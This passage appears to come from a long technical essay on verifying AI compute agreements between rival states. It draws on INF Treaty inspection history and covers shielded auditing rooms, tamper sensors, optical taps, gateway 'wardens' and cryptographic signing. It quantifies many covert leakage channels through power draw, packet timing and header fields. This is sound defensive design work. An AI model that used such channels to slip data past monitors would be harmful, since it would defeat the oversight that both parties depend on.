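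The most sensitive item was CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough to scan a railcar. The factory still made the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed, and the Americans wanted to be sure no banned SS-20 left in its place. They needed to measure the missile's second stage through its canister, but the Soviet Union didn't want them to see the rest of the design.

The memorandum solved this by restricting the image to two strips, along the upper and lower edges of a 3.39-metre length of the missile. Nothing within 69.5 centimetres of the centre line could be imaged. To check this, the Soviet side placed radiation detectors on the railcar, inside and outside the permitted zone, and both sides read them after each scan. If the scan had gone outside the zone, the inspectors had to erase the image while the host watched, then start again. The host could also measure the X-ray beam with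 its own instruments and confirm when it was on.

The host could therefore measure where the X-rays went, so it didn't have to trust the machine's software to limit the picture. The shielding and power supply of an auditing environment could work similarly, with each side using its own instruments to check a physical limit.

### The CargoScan dispute

Despite these written agreements, the two sides disagreed about switching on the machine. The last major part, the X-ray source, was installed in January 1990, and the Americans tested it and declared it ready. In late February, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history, Soviet officials raised concerns about how the system stored data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised its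 use.

On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused. By agreement, the railcar went into a building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it for more than a week. On March 9 the Soviet officials announced that it was leaving. The Americans protested and asked to see inside the canister, and the Soviets opened it for them. Two more missiles left the same day without a scan.

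Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, tells the story in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). He recalls that the Soviet side worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. The factory also faced fines for late delivery, which had reached $27,000, and the Soviet officials asked half-jokingly whether the Americans would help pay. Although the US secretary of state lodged an official protest, the Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" in the treaty, not a violation. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. By the end of March, CargoScan was scanning missiles.

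The dispute was partly about who could declare the machine ready. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, Soviet officials still had to approve the equipment and operating procedures in the summer of 1989 before scanning could begin. The Americans later acted as if the signed memorandum had settled the matter. The memorandum provided for a joint signature for the start of installation, and the parties would have done well to require another for the start of use. An AI agreement should specify who signs for the start of use and whether the host may run unmonitored work until then. Holding back one railcar for eight days was expensive, and holding back a data centre's traffic would cost far more, so the host would be under greater pressure to go ahead without the monitors.

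CargoScan came into use nearly two years after the treaty took effect. Weeks or months may therefore be enough for simple equipment, such as the sensors at Magna, but probably not for anything that can reveal the host's secrets. The parties also kept negotiating long after both posts were working. By the treaty's thirteenth year, they had amended the memorandum 16 times, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service.

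### Building a room that both sides can check

Careful custody of the computers achieves little if someone has tampered with the room. In 1979 the United States began building a new office for its Moscow embassy. Maneki writes in *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history of the typewriter case, that the building was "riddled with bugs" and that the Americans eventually rejected it. The Americans did similar things to the Soviet Union. Schneier mentions devices in a building's foundation, walls and ceiling panels.

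The host would worry that a hidden transmitter built into the auditing environment could send its secrets to the inspector. The inspector would worry about a hidden connection, such as a cable under the floor, that lets the host control the inspector's cluster or replace the cluster's output.

A prefabricated room would help with both, as it did for the Soviet inspectors at Magna. The parties could examine the empty metal shell together, bring it in under both parties' seals, and stand it on legs in the middle of a larger hall. Guards could then see all six sides, so nobody could run a cable through a wall unnoticed. The host could still bury a device in the concrete below, but the device would have to communicate across open space and through the shielding.

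Inside the shell, each of the three clusters needs its own locked and shielded cabinet. Cankaya puts each cluster inside its own air gap. This protects the host's secrets, and it also protects the inspector's check, because a stray signal from the host's cluster could reveal the claimed answer that the inspector's instructor withholds from its executor.

Every cable should enter through one visible panel, run in an open tray, and share no conduit with another party's cables. If the data links are all glass fibre, the power cable may be the only metal wire that has to enter the room. Three racks of AI hardware need cooling, so pipes or air ducts would also go through the shielding, and the parties would have to test those openings separately.

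How much shielding is enough depends on the leakage limit. Cankaya recommends focusing on the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how strong a stray signal is compared with the background noise. The engineer Claude Shannon showed that the most information a channel can carry is

*C* = *B* × log2(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second

where *B* is the range of frequencies in hertz and *S*/*N* is the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a malicious device can produce a signal one megahertz wide that would be as strong as the noise at a receiver outside. Without shielding, it could leak a million bits per second. Shielding changes this as follows.

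| Reduction in signal power | Maximum leak | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 decibels (10 thousand times) | 144 bits per second | 2 seconds |
| 100 decibels (10 billion times) | 12 bits per day | 3 weeks |
| 120 decibels (1 trillion times) | 0.12 bits per day | 5.6 years |

Forty decibels of shielding would be plenty in the server halls, where a limit of one kilobit per second may be acceptable, but it would be useless in the auditing environment. Governments already build shielded rooms for classified work, and three racks would fit in one. Cankaya considers such rooms unsuitable for mass deployment, so the server halls would need a cheaper enclosure, which nobody has developed. Jamming, which raises *N* instead of lowering *S*, could be added, but engineers still have to demonstrate it in hardware for this purpose.

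Each side should measure the finished room's shielding for itself, with its own transmitter inside and its own receiver outside. Shielding can deteriorate, for example when a door seal wears out, so one good measurement on the first day isn't enough.

### Sensors that can only raise an alarm

In Cankaya's design, the inspector installs sensors that detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the host's servers. The inspector learns only that something has set off an alarm. The same kind of sensor could monitor a cabinet door in the auditing environment.

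An alarm-only sensor can leak information through the timing of its alarms, and its silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that someone has cut the wire. It is safer to have the sensor send a regular all-clear signal and to treat a missing signal as an alarm. *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection*, by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, reported early results from a crude prototype called "Town Crier", which monitors moving cargo or stationary property. In a room shared by two rivals, the all-clear must also be impossible for the host to forge and unable to carry a hidden message.

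A chain of hashes would do both. Before installation, the inspector picks a secret number, hashes it, hashes the result, and continues for a thousand steps. The host receives the last hash, and the sensor keeps the secret. On the first day, the sensor sends hash number 999. The host hashes it once and should get the value it already has. On the second day, the sensor sends hash number 998, and so on. The host can't work out the next value, because nobody can reverse a hash. The sensor can't hide a message either, because only one value is correct each day. If the sensor detects tampering, it erases the secret and stops sending hashes, as an anti-evidence seal would.

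If a site has a hundred sensors, the host's equipment can hash the day's hundred values together and send only the result. The inspector then learns whether there was a problem at any sensor, but not which one. A siren in the guardroom can alert both sides' guards immediately, without waiting for the daily message. The main drawback is that a flat battery looks the same as an intrusion.

### Supplying the power

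Cankaya asks how to power the auditing environment securely but does not answer the question. Power lines and radio have the highest bandwidth of the side channels Cankaya surveys. Hidden electronics also need a power source, as the coil in the Moscow typewriter showed.

A computer draws more current when it works harder, so anyone who measures the current in its power cable learns something about what the computer is doing. A malicious computer could vary its workload to send data this way. At one bit per minute, it would leak a 256-bit key in a little over four hours. The leak needs a receiver, which could be another of the inspector's devices on the same circuit or a compromised meter.

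The host could use its control of the power against the inspector. The inspector would notice a complete blackout, but a brief dip in voltage can make a computer produce a wrong answer. The host could time a dip to spoil an audit and then blame the inspector's hardware. A blackout could also turn off the lights and cameras long enough for someone to open a cabinet. Lifflander recalls that the lighting briefly failed on March 1, 1990, while he was measuring the disputed missile inside the railcar. He doesn't suggest this was deliberate, and the inspectors' equipment list included torches.

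The INF Treaty gave each inspecting side the right to install its own main and backup power. The Americans listed a 250-kilovolt-ampere generator for Votkinsk, with a switch that would start it automatically and battery units to supply power until it was running. The Soviet post at Magna had batteries that could run its equipment for up to 30 minutes. Those arrangements suited posts outside the factory fence, but they are harder to copy inside a room that contains the host's secrets.

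| Supply | Signals on the power line | Protection if the host cuts the power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's supply with filters | Stops fast signals but not slow ones | None | The host can still disturb the inspector's computers |
| Batteries charged outside the room | Reveals little except the total energy used | Lasts as long as the charge | Weight and fire risk |
| Inspector's own generator or line | The inspector controls the other end of the cable | Good, unless the host sabotages it | The host gains a new route for leaks |

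Filters can't solve the problem alone, because they have to let through the mains current and the ordinary rise and fall in demand. Cankaya notes that workers assemble and test the best filters mostly by hand, in small numbers. That could supply three racks, but a whole data centre would need a design that factories can mass-produce.

The parties can break the power connection by using two sets of batteries, charging one outside while the other runs the room. But if the three racks of AI hardware draw 100 kilowatts each, even the Votkinsk generator couldn't run them, and eight hours of operation would take about 16 tonnes of batteries at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. The energy used between charges could also still carry a message. If someone outside can tell apart 100 levels of charge, each swap can leak log2(100), or 6.6 bits. At three swaps a day, leaking a key would take 13 days. Burning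 off the unused energy before each swap would remove this signal, because every battery would come out equally empty.

A mixed system may be more practical. The host could power the executors through filters, with equipment that keeps total demand constant by wasting whatever power the computers don't use. Each party's instructor could run on its own battery inside the sealed cabinet. At 100 watts, an instructor needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 16 kilograms of batteries. The cameras, alarm sensors and emergency lights should also have separate batteries, so that they outlast any blackout the host could cause. Together, these batteries would protect the comparison of answers and the physical monitoring of the room. But no one has shown that the constant-demand equipment can hide a deliberate signal well enough to meet a limit of a few bits, and a red team should try to break it before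 any host relies on it.

The parties also need a rule for outages, and CargoScan had a useful one. If the machine broke down and the inspectors couldn't repair it within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan. But if the host or events beyond anyone's control had caused the fault, the missile had to wait for the repair. In a data centre, whoever supplies the power could take responsibility for power failures, which would avoid many arguments about blame.

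The taps need the same protection in hundreds of places. A tap that uses 50 watts could run for an hour on a battery about the size of a laptop's, which would cover short interruptions. When the battery runs out, the link should stop along with its tap.

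## Connecting the devices so that both sides can watch every signal

Once the devices are in their racks and have power, technicians must connect them. The wiring must let a device the host distrusts read the host's secrets, while showing the host everything the device sends out. It must also show the inspector whether the host has interfered with those messages. Cankaya's approach sends every message as light through glass fibre and copies the light wherever one side needs to check the other.

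### Parts without electronics

An optical splitter divides the light in one fibre between two or more others. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes the simplest kind as two strands of glass fused so that light leaks from one core into the other. Another kind is a glass chip with etched channels. Neither contains transistors or software, and both sides can examine either kind under a microscope. If a thorough examination would destroy the part, Cankaya wants it to be replaceable while the system runs, so that inspectors can send it to a laboratory at short notice.

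A splitter can also combine signals, according to FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*, a guide for fibre technicians. The side that is watching could therefore shine light back into the link through the fibre that carries its copy. To prevent this, the parties also need an optical isolator on that fibre. Isolators let light through in only one direction, and network engineers commonly use them to protect lasers from reflections.

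Splitting also weakens the light. By Cankaya's figures, a typical laser on a 400-gigabit link emits one to two milliwatts per channel. Diverting 10% gives the observer 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts, and the best simple receiver Cankaya cites needs about 0.11. At twice the signalling speed, the best such receiver needs about 0.33, so the observer would need an amplifier or a more sensitive detector. Diverting more light would harm the host's link. Cankaya infers from Meta's records of its data centres that even a 10% split would measurably raise the failure rate across a large site.

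These limits mainly affect taps on the very fast links between AI chips. On links to the outside world, an active tap can read the traffic and retransmit it with a new laser. Links that carry only hashes or verdicts can be slower, which makes weak light easier to read.

### From the tap to the inspector

A hash from the inspector's tap takes this route:

1. The inspector's processor computes the hash of a group of packets and sends it out as pulses of light.
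2. A splitter gives the host a copy of the pulses.
3. The host computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two.
4. The original pulses enter a gateway that belongs to the host. The gateway turns them into an electrical signal, then sends the same bits on with its own laser, at times that the host has chosen.
5. A second splitter, on the gateway's output, returns a copy to the inspector's processor, which checks that the gateway changed nothing.
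6. The hash continues to the inspector.

The host's comparison in step 3 catches a false hash, but the tap could still hide a message in how it sends correct bits. It could vary the colour or polarisation of the light in a way the host's receiver ignores, or vary the gaps between messages. Cankaya cites a calculation that timing alone could carry up to 81,913 bits per second on a one-gigabit link. The gateway removes these signals because it passes on only the bits.

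A splitter lets the host see a bad message but not stop it. The host could make the gateway hold each hash until its own result matches, so that a false hash never leaves the building. A delay of about a second would not affect the inspector, since an audit may come weeks later.

The inspector needs the second splitter because the host could change or drop hashes at the gateway. If the tap signs its hashes, the inspector can detect a changed one at home. The returned copy also lets the tap detect a missing one immediately. But the tap must report the problem through a gateway that the host controls, and Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open questions. One option is for the tap to stop signing, so that the missing signatures alert the inspector. The returned copy is also a path from the host into the inspector's processor, so the circuit that receives it should only compare bits.

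The host could also drop messages on the long route from the building to the inspector. Cankaya suggests having the tap sign a running summary of all its hashes, which would expose any gap, but does not settle where the inspector's receiving equipment should be.

If the tap sits in the line and re-sends the host's traffic, the host also has to worry that the tap could edit it. Cankaya proposes that the host place splitters before and after the tap and compare what went in with what came out.

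### Sending challenges into the auditing environment

The link that carries the inspector's list of hashes into the auditing environment must be one-way, because the inspector's cluster at the receiving end will soon process the host's secrets.

An isolator blocks light of a given wavelength, but a malicious device might use a different one. Cankaya therefore wants the sending end to have a laser and no receiver, and the receiving end to have a receiver and no laser. Ordinary network equipment combines a laser and a receiver, so the parties would need special parts or have to remove the unwanted half. The host also watches the link with splitters on both sides of the isolator to check for light travelling backwards, which would mean something is wrong.

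The one-way link doesn't limit what the inspector can send in. If the inspector picks 1,000 hashes out of a million, there are C(1,000,000, 1,000) possible choices, so the selection can carry about 11,400 bits, or some 1,400 characters of text. This leaks none of the host's secrets, but it is enough to activate a hidden program in the inspector's cluster and specify what it should search for. The parties could remove most of this freedom by choosing the records with a random number that neither of them controls. The inspector could then no longer pick out suspicious records, so the parties might reserve a small quota for targeted challenges.

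### Inside the auditing environment

The host's plaintext must also reach all three clusters. In Cankaya's design, one fibre carries it to a splitter, and each cluster receives a share of the same light. In each cluster, the fibre should end at the instructor, so the executor never receives the host's claimed answer.

The outputs follow the same pattern as the tap's hashes. Splitters copy each cluster's verdict to the other clusters for comparison, and if the clusters agree, the result leaves through the host's gateway. A final splitter sends a copy of the result to both sides.

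Cankaya leaves open whose device should produce the light that enters the first splitter. If it belongs to the inspector, another foreign machine handles the host's plaintext, but if it belongs to the host, the inspector has to consider what a dishonest sender could do.

Every cluster gets the same light, but the clusters have different receivers. A host that sends a pulse at borderline strength might make one receiver read a 1 and another a 0. The clusters would then disagree, which gives the host another way to block an audit it wants to avoid. Changing the plaintext wouldn't work, because it would no longer match the tap's hash. The hash doesn't protect software settings or other data that never crossed a tap.

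The host's own transmitter is probably still the better choice, since the host already has the plaintext. The host could first publish a hash of the whole package, including the settings. Each cluster would hash what it received and request a repeat if the hashes didn't match. The host could then delay an audit but couldn't give different clusters different data. The hash check wouldn't protect a cluster against input designed to exploit a flaw in its software. For that, the inspector relies mainly on the three clusters having different hardware and software, so one malicious file is unlikely to corrupt them all in the same way.

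### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing is enough for the contents of a message, because the host has to produce the contents later and the auditing environment can recompute them. The header, which is the addressing and control information around the contents, needs more than hashing because some of its fields are arbitrary and nobody normally stores them. A dishonest host could use those fields to smuggle results out.

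Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device to deal with this. It sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the host's equipment removes internet encryption, so it normally reads plaintext. It combines the hashing and re-sending described above with an "active warden", which rewrites headers as traffic passes.

For example, a computer in the data centre could hide data in two of the fields it sets when it opens a connection. It picks a port number from about 28,000 options, which can carry nearly 15 bits, and a 32-bit starting number for counting the data it sends. At 1,000 connections a second, it could hide about 47 kilobits per second, far above a limit of one kilobit per second. The warden replaces both numbers and keeps a table of the old and new values so that replies still reach the right program.

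The warden also holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, but the host can still signal through the number of packets and their order. On a 100-gigabit link, up to 625,000 small packets fit into each 10-millisecond window, so the host can send about 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kilobits per second, by varying the number. If 1,000 connections each send one packet per window, the order can carry much more, about 8,500 bits per window, or 850 kilobits per second. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that every connection send a fixed number of packets per window, in a fixed order. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

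The device does not stop the host from sending in secret instructions, because customers' prompts can contain anything and instructions can be hidden among them. The defence depends on making it hard to get the results out.

Each hash must also cover enough text to resist a dictionary attack. A language model picks each token from about 200,000 possibilities, so if each hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash every possibility in advance and look up the host's answers in a table.

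Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together. For the ten-token figure, they assume that an attacker would have to try 1,000 likely options for each token, which looks too optimistic. Cankaya's overview gives a perplexity of about 6.5 for a 13-billion-parameter model, meaning that predicting the next token is on average as hard as choosing among 6.5 equally likely options. An attacker who used such a model to rank guesses would need only about 135 million guesses (6.5^10) for a typical ten-token sequence. For 100 tokens, the attacker would need about 10^81, which is too many to try. The parties should therefore hash at least 100 tokens together, unless each packet also contains something that the inspector can't predict.

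### A coin flip between rivals

The warden could set some fields to zero, but others have to be unpredictable. If outsiders could guess a connection's starting number, they could insert false data or take over the connection. But if one side chose these random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. So the host and the inspector each supply a device, and the two devices generate the numbers together, using the same exchange of hashes that the two sides could use to choose which unit to install.

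Suppose they need eight random bits.

1. The host's device picks 10110010 and the inspector's device picks 01101100.
2. Each device adds a long random string to its bits, hashes the result and sends the hash to the other.
3. When both hashes have arrived, each device reveals its bits and its long string. The other device checks them against the hash.
4. The devices combine the two sets of bits. The result has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match.

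| | |
|---|---|
| Host's bits | 10110010 |
| Inspector's bits | 01101100 |
| Combined result | 11011110 |

If the host had revealed its bits first, with no hashes, the inspector could have produced any result it liked. To get 00000000, for example, it could have sent back 10110010. The hashes prevent this, and the long strings stop either side from working out the other's bits by hashing all 256 possible sets of eight. As long as one side chooses at random and keeps its choice secret until the reveal, all 256 results are equally likely.

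The devices produce these numbers in bulk beforehand, so packets don't have to wait for them. The warden must use them in order, because if it could choose between the next two numbers, each choice would carry a hidden bit. Both sides watch the warden's output through splitters and check that each field contains the right number, so neither side has to trust the warden, whoever built it.

One weakness is that both devices hold the numbers before the warden uses them. If the inspector's device leaked its list, the inspector's government could predict the host's connections and attack them. The host therefore has to contain the coin-flip device as carefully as the hash processor.

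Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the same method might generate encryption keys, since a host that chose its own keys could hide messages in them. This would be a bad arrangement for the host, because the inspector's device would hold the host's keys, which are short enough to leak. Placing the tap where the traffic is already plaintext would be safer.

### Speed and cost

Nobody has built the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips sends out about 40 gigabytes of customer traffic per second if each token is sent inefficiently in its own packet. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry that traffic, but it is about 10,000 times faster than the simulation.

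The gap is weak evidence about whether the design will work, because Python is slow and the real device would use dedicated circuits. Cankaya and colleagues propose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A mid-range FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its logic.

It is less certain that the warden can be built. An earlier research team reprogrammed a commercial network switch to act as a warden on 100-gigabit links, but assumed that a single trusted party ran it. Cankaya says nobody has yet made a warden in fixed FPGA circuits, which a treaty would probably require. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

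Cankaya's estimates for the taps themselves are low:

| Links | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|
| To the outside world | About 0.01% |
| Between AI chips and storage | About 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Between groups of AI chips | About 0.2% to 1.5%, with random sampling |

The first figure comes from a site that cost about $9.3 billion. Cankaya allows for 100 times the expected traffic and counts 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, a total of $885,000. This covers only parts, not the physical security that stops someone from running a cable around the taps, and it doesn't itemise the coin-flip devices or the host's gateways. Even if the full design needed ten times as much hardware, the parts would cost about 0.1% of what the site cost, well within Cankaya's 1% target. Guards and inspections will probably cost more than the electronics.

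A failed tap could also be expensive. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 AI chips earns about $100,000 a day, and it earns nothing while a failed tap blocks its only link. So the host will want a spare tap beside each working one, and the parties will have to watch the spare just as closely.

### How nuclear inspectors copy an operator's signal

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a simpler version of this wiring problem. At some plants, the operator and the IAEA measure material with the same neutron detector but count the pulses with separate electronics. *Data Splitter for Joint Use with Oversight Agencies* (DeRoller, Poland and Chapman, 2015) describes how the operator took a measurement, then someone moved the cables from the operator's counter to the agency's for a second one. This wore out the cables, and the agency had to trust that the operator was measuring the same material both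 times.

Two American laboratories, Savannah River and Oak Ridge, built a box that gives each side its own copy of the pulses. An ordinary T-shaped cable splitter would have connected both sides to the same piece of metal, so the operator could have changed the agency's count by attaching a circuit that cancelled pulses or added false ones. In the new box, each output passes through a component that carries the signal across a gap as light, so interference on one output can't reach the other. The developers attacked the box with a pulse-cancelling circuit and couldn't remove any counts from the agency's side. However, the cables on either side of the box had no protection. Tolk and Zendel would consider this a serious weakness, since they assume the adversary can reach any cable outside a tamper-indicating enclosure.

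Sandia developed a second device with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a box about the size of a pack of cards, installed in the operator's signal cable close to the sensor. The box copies the data bit by bit, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspector. The operator's signal passes straight through, even when the box has no power.

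The developers tested EDAS at the Springfields nuclear fuel factory in England, on a barcode scanner and a weighing scale at the gate for uranium cylinders. Over nine months, the boxes copied 698 barcode readings and 663 weighings. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the copies matched the operator's records perfectly, and that the operator was satisfied that the boxes hadn't interfered with the plant.

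Hymel and Thomas (2016) report in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* that the trial also showed the box couldn't detect whether someone had disconnected the operator's cable, or whether data was travelling along wires in the cable that the box didn't monitor. The next version could detect both. Its parts cost about $370 per box in a batch of ten.

This is good evidence that an inspectorate can copy an operator's signal accurately for months in a working factory without disturbing it. But the AI problem is harder in several ways. The improved box handles 1.5 megabits per second, while a tap might have to handle 400 gigabits per second. Euratom also receives the data itself, so the operator doesn't have to worry about hidden messages to the inspector.

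The two systems also need to respond in opposite ways when the monitoring device is disconnected. A factory operator can unplug the Euratom box, join the two ends of the cable and carry on working. That is acceptable in a fuel factory, where the copied signal only supplements the inspectors' own measurements. In a data centre, the connection should stop working if the tap is disconnected, because the tap's record is the main evidence.

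### What the parties still have to trust

Cankaya said this approach requires "only trust in physics and basic cryptography". That fairly describes what the two sides have to trust in common, because no processor has to satisfy both. Each side still has to trust some chips of its own and the people who inspected the glass and the cables.

Simple measurements can't show that a splitter has no hidden output. A hidden third output that takes 1% of the light would add a loss of about 0.04 decibels, while an ordinary connector typically loses 0.35, so a technician with a light meter would probably miss it. This could be disastrous on the fibre that carries plaintext into the auditing environment, though it would do little harm on a link that carries only hashes. The two sides therefore have to look inside the splitters, destroying some of them. Random selection should work better here than it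 does for chips, because splitters are cheap and an extra strand of glass is much easier to find than an altered transistor.

Receivers are harder to check because fast ones contain complex signal processors. If the inspector's government had secretly altered the host's receiver, the host might see correct hashes while the tap sent something else. Each side therefore needs receivers from a source it trusts.

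The parties can avoid much of this complexity on the hash link by keeping that link slow. If a tap on a full 400-gigabit link makes one hash for every 100 packets of 200 bytes, it outputs 640 megabits per second. With one hash per megabyte, it outputs about 13 megabits per second. At either speed, the hash link can use simple on-off pulses, which a light sensor and a basic circuit can read. But audits take more computation when each hash covers more data, because a megabyte might contain pieces of a thousand different conversations, and the auditing environment would have to rerun part of each one. One hash per 100 packets therefore looks like the better compromise. The side of the tap that reads the host's traffic will still need fast, complex receivers.

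Splitters and coin flips don't protect against a cable that goes around them, and one undeclared 400-gigabit fibre could carry 400 million times the one-kilobit limit. The Springfields boxes had the same weakness, since they copied everything that passed through them but couldn't have detected a cable that bypassed them. The inspector can make a bypass harder by placing taps at more than one point along each route, so that traffic missing from one record shows up in another. But a fibre that runs straight from a server to the outside would avoid every tap. To find it, someone has to trace every cable in the building and keep checking for new ones.

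## Testing the installed devices and starting the cross-check

Tracing the cables shows where the signals go, but the two sides also have to check that the taps hash the right packets and that the three clusters will reject a false record. They do this by commissioning the system, which means testing it in stages before it handles any secrets. Cankaya leaves setup out of scope, so the two sides would have to write the procedure themselves. A sensible order would be as follows.

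| Step | What happens | Who may watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and wiring | Staff check each device and cable against the records and drawings | Both sides, with every cabinet open |
| 2. Software | Each party loads its own cluster and announces a hash of what it loaded | Both sides |
| 3. Signing keys | Each device that signs creates its own key | Both sides see the public half, nobody sees the secret half |
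| 4. Known cases | The system audits invented traffic with known answers | Both sides see everything |
| 5. Wrong cases | The system audits traffic with planted errors | Both sides see the results, but only the planter knows the errors in advance |
| 6. Real secrets | The host admits its own models and traffic | Both sides see only the agreed result |

Until step 6 the room contains nothing secret, so either side can open a device, take it away or replace it. A fault found at step 5 delays the work by a few days. If the same fault were found a month later, the computer containing it would have handled the host's model weights and may never leave the building.

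### From the wiring check to the first real audit

To check the wiring, technicians can switch on one laser at a time and look at every receiver. Light should reach exactly the receivers connected to that laser in the drawing. Technicians can also compare each device's electrical fingerprint with the one recorded before the random draw.

The host can check the software by building the inspector's programs from their source code on its own computer and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of what the inspector loaded. If the hashes differ, the loaded programs weren't built from the source code the host read. A tap built from an FPGA has a configuration file instead of software. Once both sides have checked that file, they should disable the port used to load it.

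The known cases can use a public AI model and invented prompts, so they contain nothing confidential. They should test the whole path from tap to verdict on every type of chip the host uses. To be 95% confident that a cluster fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 audits, the parties need about 30,000 consecutive audits without a fault, which takes about a month at 1,000 audits a day.

A system that approves everything would pass all of those tests, so the parties also need cases that should fail:

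- change one word in a recorded answer
- name a permitted model in the manifest but use a different one
- withhold the data behind one hash
- send one cluster a different package from the other two
- make one cluster return a false verdict
- disconnect a tap while traffic is flowing

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, ran a small version of such a test on the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They planted three errors in a record of 100 training steps: false measurements at steps 19 and 35, and a skipped update at step 51. A checking program then picked ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the recalculated size was about 0.085. The random check stopped there and never reached the skipped update. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two errors. Commissioning tests should likewise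 aim at every planted error, because a random sample may miss some.

A device with a hidden switch could pass every test and misbehave later. The inspector's instructor can increase the chance of catching this by keeping a few thousand known cases and mixing them into the real audits for as long as the system runs. Some of these later test cases should use the host's own models, because a compromised executor might recognise the public model and behave correctly only with that model.

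When the tests are over, both sides should sign off on the start of use, which would avoid a dispute like the one over CargoScan. The host can then bring in its least valuable secrets first, such as an old model, and wait some weeks before bringing in its best model.

### Signing keys that have to last

The inspector uses a tap's signature to verify that a hash came from the tap and not from the host's gateway. The tap should create its signing key before it sees any of the host's traffic, because a malicious tap could choose a key whose public half encodes a hidden message of hundreds of bits. At step 3 the tap has no secrets to encode, but a replacement key created a year later could leak an entire encryption key.

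It would therefore be best to fix all of a tap's future keys on the first day. A method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s makes this possible using only a hash function. To sign a 256-bit summary, a device does the following.

1. In advance, it creates two secret numbers for each of the 256 positions, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512.
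2. To sign, it reveals one secret number for each position, matching the bits of the summary.
3. The receiver hashes the revealed numbers and compares them with the published hashes.

Each set of numbers can sign only one message, but a tree of hashes can tie millions of sets to a single 256-bit value. If the tap signs a summary of its hashes once a minute, it needs 525,600 sets a year, so a tree of 4.2 million sets lasts almost eight years. Each signature is about 17 kilobytes, which is very little data at one a minute.

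Lamport's scheme also stops a tap from hiding messages in its signatures while resisting quantum computers. RSA can do the first, but a large quantum computer could break it. ML-DSA, the main American standard for quantum-resistant signatures, allows many valid signatures for the same message, so a tap could hide information in its choice of signature. In Lamport's scheme, the tap can reveal only the numbers it committed to on the first day.

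Signing twice with the same set of secret numbers reveals more of them, which can let someone forge a signature. The tap therefore needs a counter that never goes backwards, even after a power cut. The parties should test this during commissioning by cutting the power while the tap is signing.

### Replacing an algorithm in fixed logic

Fixed logic protects a tap from malicious updates, but it also prevents updates that would repair the tap's cryptography. The events of November and December 2026 make this a serious drawback.

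In November Anthropic published an attack on some problems in lattice mathematics, which ML-DSA and several other new standards depend on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks on those standards. The group expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten systems in use.

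The other findings concern older cryptography. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. NIST (2026) remains confident in the new standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old standards.

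Neither the companies nor NIST has named the affected algorithms. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common choice for signing keys, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already recommended larger keys before these discoveries. If Valsorda is right, a host might be able to work out a tap's secret key from its public one and forge hashes, so a tap designed in the summer of 2026 with an ordinary elliptic-curve key could already be obsolete.

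Lamport's scheme uses neither elliptic curves nor lattices, but both it and the tap's records depend on the hash function. None of the public statements mentions a weakness in a hash function, but this is limited reassurance because the companies are withholding the details.

The hash function also has to stay secure for longer than the signatures. A signature is mainly needed until the hash reaches the inspector, who stores a copy that the host can't change. But if someone breaks the hash function five years later, the host might be able to produce innocent data that matches an old hash. To guard against this, each tap could compute two hashes of different designs, such as SHA-2 and SHA-3, so that the host would have to find false data that matches both. On a full 400-gigabit link, with one pair of hashes for every 100 packets, this would double the output to about 1.3 gigabits per second.

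There are three ways to make the cryptography replaceable. The first is a software update, which is quick and cheap, but anyone who steals the update key can alter every tap at once. The second is to build two signature schemes into the tap, so that a forger has to break both, but this adds circuits to inspect. CIRG recommends this kind of combination, as well as designs that let users replace a scheme quickly. The third is to put the hashing and signing circuits on a removable card that can be swapped for a new one.

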